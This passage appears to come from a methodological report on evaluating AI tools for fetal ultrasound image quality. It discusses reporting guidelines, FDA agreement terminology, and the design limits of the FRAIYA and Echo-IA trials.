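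If the AI and the comparison reader are equally good and give different verdicts on 18% of images, the study has about an 82% chance of meeting the first condition and an 85% chance of meeting the second. The chance of meeting both is closer to 70%, so a funder might reasonably ask for more operators.

Assessors may answer "cannot tell", which counts as a rejection because the sonographer would need another picture. If the AI gives no verdict, that counts as a wrong answer. For example, if the AI gives no verdict on 20 of the 216 rejected images and correctly rejects 180 of the other 196, its agreement is 92% with the 20 excluded and 83% with them included. Researchers should report the number of ungradable images and show the results both ways.

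The researchers calculate confidence intervals by resampling operators, keeping each operator's scans together. Eight assessors are too few to resample in the same way, so the researchers repeat the analysis, leaving out a different assessor each time. Results for single planes are only descriptive because each plane would have about 36 rejected images, enough to estimate a 90% rate to within 10 percentage points at best.

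### What the reporting guidelines require

Four guidelines apply to different parts of such a study:

| Guideline | Current version | On the reference standard | On the people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRRAS, for agreement and reliability studies | 2011 | No separate item; it concerns agreement between raters | Number, training and experience of raters; blinding; independence; repeat readings |
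| CLAIM, for AI in medical imaging | 2024 update | How researchers made it, why they chose it, and its likely errors | Number and qualifications of annotators; variability between and within them; how they settled disagreements |
| STARD-AI, for diagnostic accuracy studies of AI | 2025 | How researchers made it and why they chose it | Whether those who set the standard knew the AI's result |
| DECIDE-AI, for early use in live clinics | 2022 | Not its main concern | Users' characteristics and their familiarity with the system |

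Kottner, Audigé and colleagues published the GRRAS reporting guidelines in 2011. The 15 items, listed in *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021), include how the researchers chose the sample size, the interval between repeat readings, what clinical information the raters had, and the statistical uncertainty and practical relevance of the results. A successor, GRRAS-COSMIN, is in preparation, according to the review protocol *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*.

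GRRAS is more useful before a study than after it. In *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) recommend settling the main statistical questions, including which raters the results should apply to, when planning the study.

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed requirements for labels. It requires enough detail for another team to recreate the reference standard, including the instructions that annotators received. For subjective grades, Tejani and colleagues recommend giving annotators an atlas of examples and making it available for review. A fetal study could publish a borderline image for each criterion. Tejani and colleagues also advise against the term "ground truth", because it suggests that the absolute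 truth is known when the label may be uncertain.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) builds on the 2015 STARD checklist for diagnostic tests. It suits studies that claim accuracy, while GRRAS fits better when a study measures only agreement. The STARD items on blinding apply equally well to agreement studies.

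DECIDE-AI has 27 recommended items, 17 of them specific to AI, according to The Publication Plan's *DECIDE-AI* (2022). *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* explains that it treats users as study participants and makes a comparison group optional. A fetal scanning trial that follows it would therefore describe the sonographers as carefully as the pregnant women and report how much practice the sonographers had with the software.

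Completing a checklist does not improve the labels, and many papers do not complete one. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* describes a review of 118 papers, of which 12 supplied a completed CLAIM checklist. Another 70 mentioned following it but gave no proof. When the reviewers checked the claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

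### Why the FDA asks for "positive percent agreement"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes agreement from accuracy in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Under this guidance, a company may report sensitivity and specificity only against a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. A company using any other comparator does the same calculations but calls the results *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement*.

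"Positive percent agreement" is a better term than "sensitivity" when AI is compared with expert sonographers, because "sensitivity" implies a known truth, which the experts' readings do not supply. Agreement and accuracy can differ widely, as a dental example shows. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reports that one commercial AI platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% for disease around the tooth root when the standard was a consensus reading of the same images, but 47.9% when the standard was blinded readings of 3D X-ray scans. The 92.3% is better described as positive percent agreement.

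The FDA's measures depend on which rater is the comparator. In the earlier table of 200 transventricular images, the AI rejected 14 of the 20 images that the assessor rejected, so negative percent agreement is 70%. If the AI were the comparator, it would be 14 of the 18 images that the AI rejected, or 78%. The symmetric negative agreement used elsewhere in medical statistics is 74%. The FDA therefore wants companies to state the calculation, describe the comparator, and report the two-by-two table and confidence intervals.

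The FDA guidance sometimes allows an expert panel to construct a reference standard from clinical criteria. The panel must do this independently of the new test's results, and preferably before the study collects any data. The product label must then describe the standard. A company with a fetal plane AI might argue that a panel with written criteria qualifies, and the FDA recommends consulting the agency first. In a research paper, "percent agreement with a panel of three sonographers" is clearer whether or not the panel qualifies.

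The 2007 guidance remains final but is not binding. Its simple confidence intervals assume one sample per patient, so they do not suit six images of the same fetus. The FDA has also drafted newer guidance for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, and has listed it for completion.

### What FRAIYA and Echo-IA can settle

FRAIYA was registered in February 2026 with scan duration and anomaly detection as its primary outcomes, which matter directly to patients and clinics. The original ISRCTN entry used a call to the parents six weeks after birth to determine whether a diagnosis was correct. An update in June 2026, about two months after recruitment began, changed the standard to diagnosis after birth, confirmation by a specialist, or both. It also added referrals, recalls for repeat scans and false positives as secondary outcomes, which would show whether any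 gain in detection came from referring more women.

With thousands of scans in each group, FRAIYA should measure the time saved very precisely, but differences in detection will be harder to measure precisely. Congenital anomalies affect roughly 2% of UK pregnancies, according to King's College London's *Spinout team awarded £1.75 million NIHR grant for AI-powered fetal ultrasound trial* (2025). If the 9,566 women are split evenly, each group would include about 96 affected pregnancies, and perhaps fewer, because the trial excludes high-risk pregnancies and known anomalies. If the usual scan detected 70% of them and the AI-supported scan 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 22 percentage points.

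The detection rate could also understate the benefit of AI, because a mild defect that the AI group's scan detects counts as a success, while a similar one that the usual scan misses may never be counted. Comparing confirmed anomalies detected per 1,000 women randomised would avoid this problem, since both groups should have about the same number of affected fetuses.

FRAIYA cannot show which part of the new workflow caused any difference between the groups. The AI group gets AI help during the scan and a second review afterwards, which the Health Research Authority's *Fraiya study version 1* describes as expert review supported by AI tools. A second expert might find extra anomalies without any AI. Separating the effects would require a third group that has a usual scan and an expert review. The registered outcomes also omit image quality, so the trial will not show whether specialists would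 accept the images.

*Study Comparing Two Image Acquisition Modalities for Second-trimester Pregnancy Screening Ultrasound (Echo-IA)* (2025) is a French study of Samsung's Live View Assist, which recognises the required views during the scan, freezes them and ticks them off a list. The primary outcome is image quality. The aim is to show that the 20 mandatory images Live View Assist validates are not inferior to those a sonographer takes and validates by hand. An image is acceptable only if every criterion on a French scoring grid is rated good or acceptable.

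Echo-IA planned to randomise 50 women at one clinic in Toulouse and use the image as the statistical unit, according to the copy of its registry entry on Syfrah. If the groups are equal, each has 25 women and 500 images. If 85% of images are acceptable in both groups, treating the images as independent gives a confidence interval of ±4.4 points for the difference. If images of the same woman have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, each group's 500 images carry about as much information as 172 independent images, and the interval widens to ±7.5 points. With a margin of 5 points, the AI could therefore pass when the images are treated as independent but fail when the analysis accounts for the correlation.

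The entry also lists no masking. Assessors who know which images came from the AI may judge them differently, but the researchers could prevent this by removing the software's marks and mixing the two sets. They would also need to rate a view as unacceptable if the AI never captured it, or the AI's score would improve whenever it skipped a difficult view.

With those precautions, Echo-IA can show whether the software saves images of similar quality when one clinic uses it. The study is far too small to show an effect on detection. At a rate of 2%, 50 pregnancies would include one anomaly, and the study excludes women whose fetus has a known malformation.
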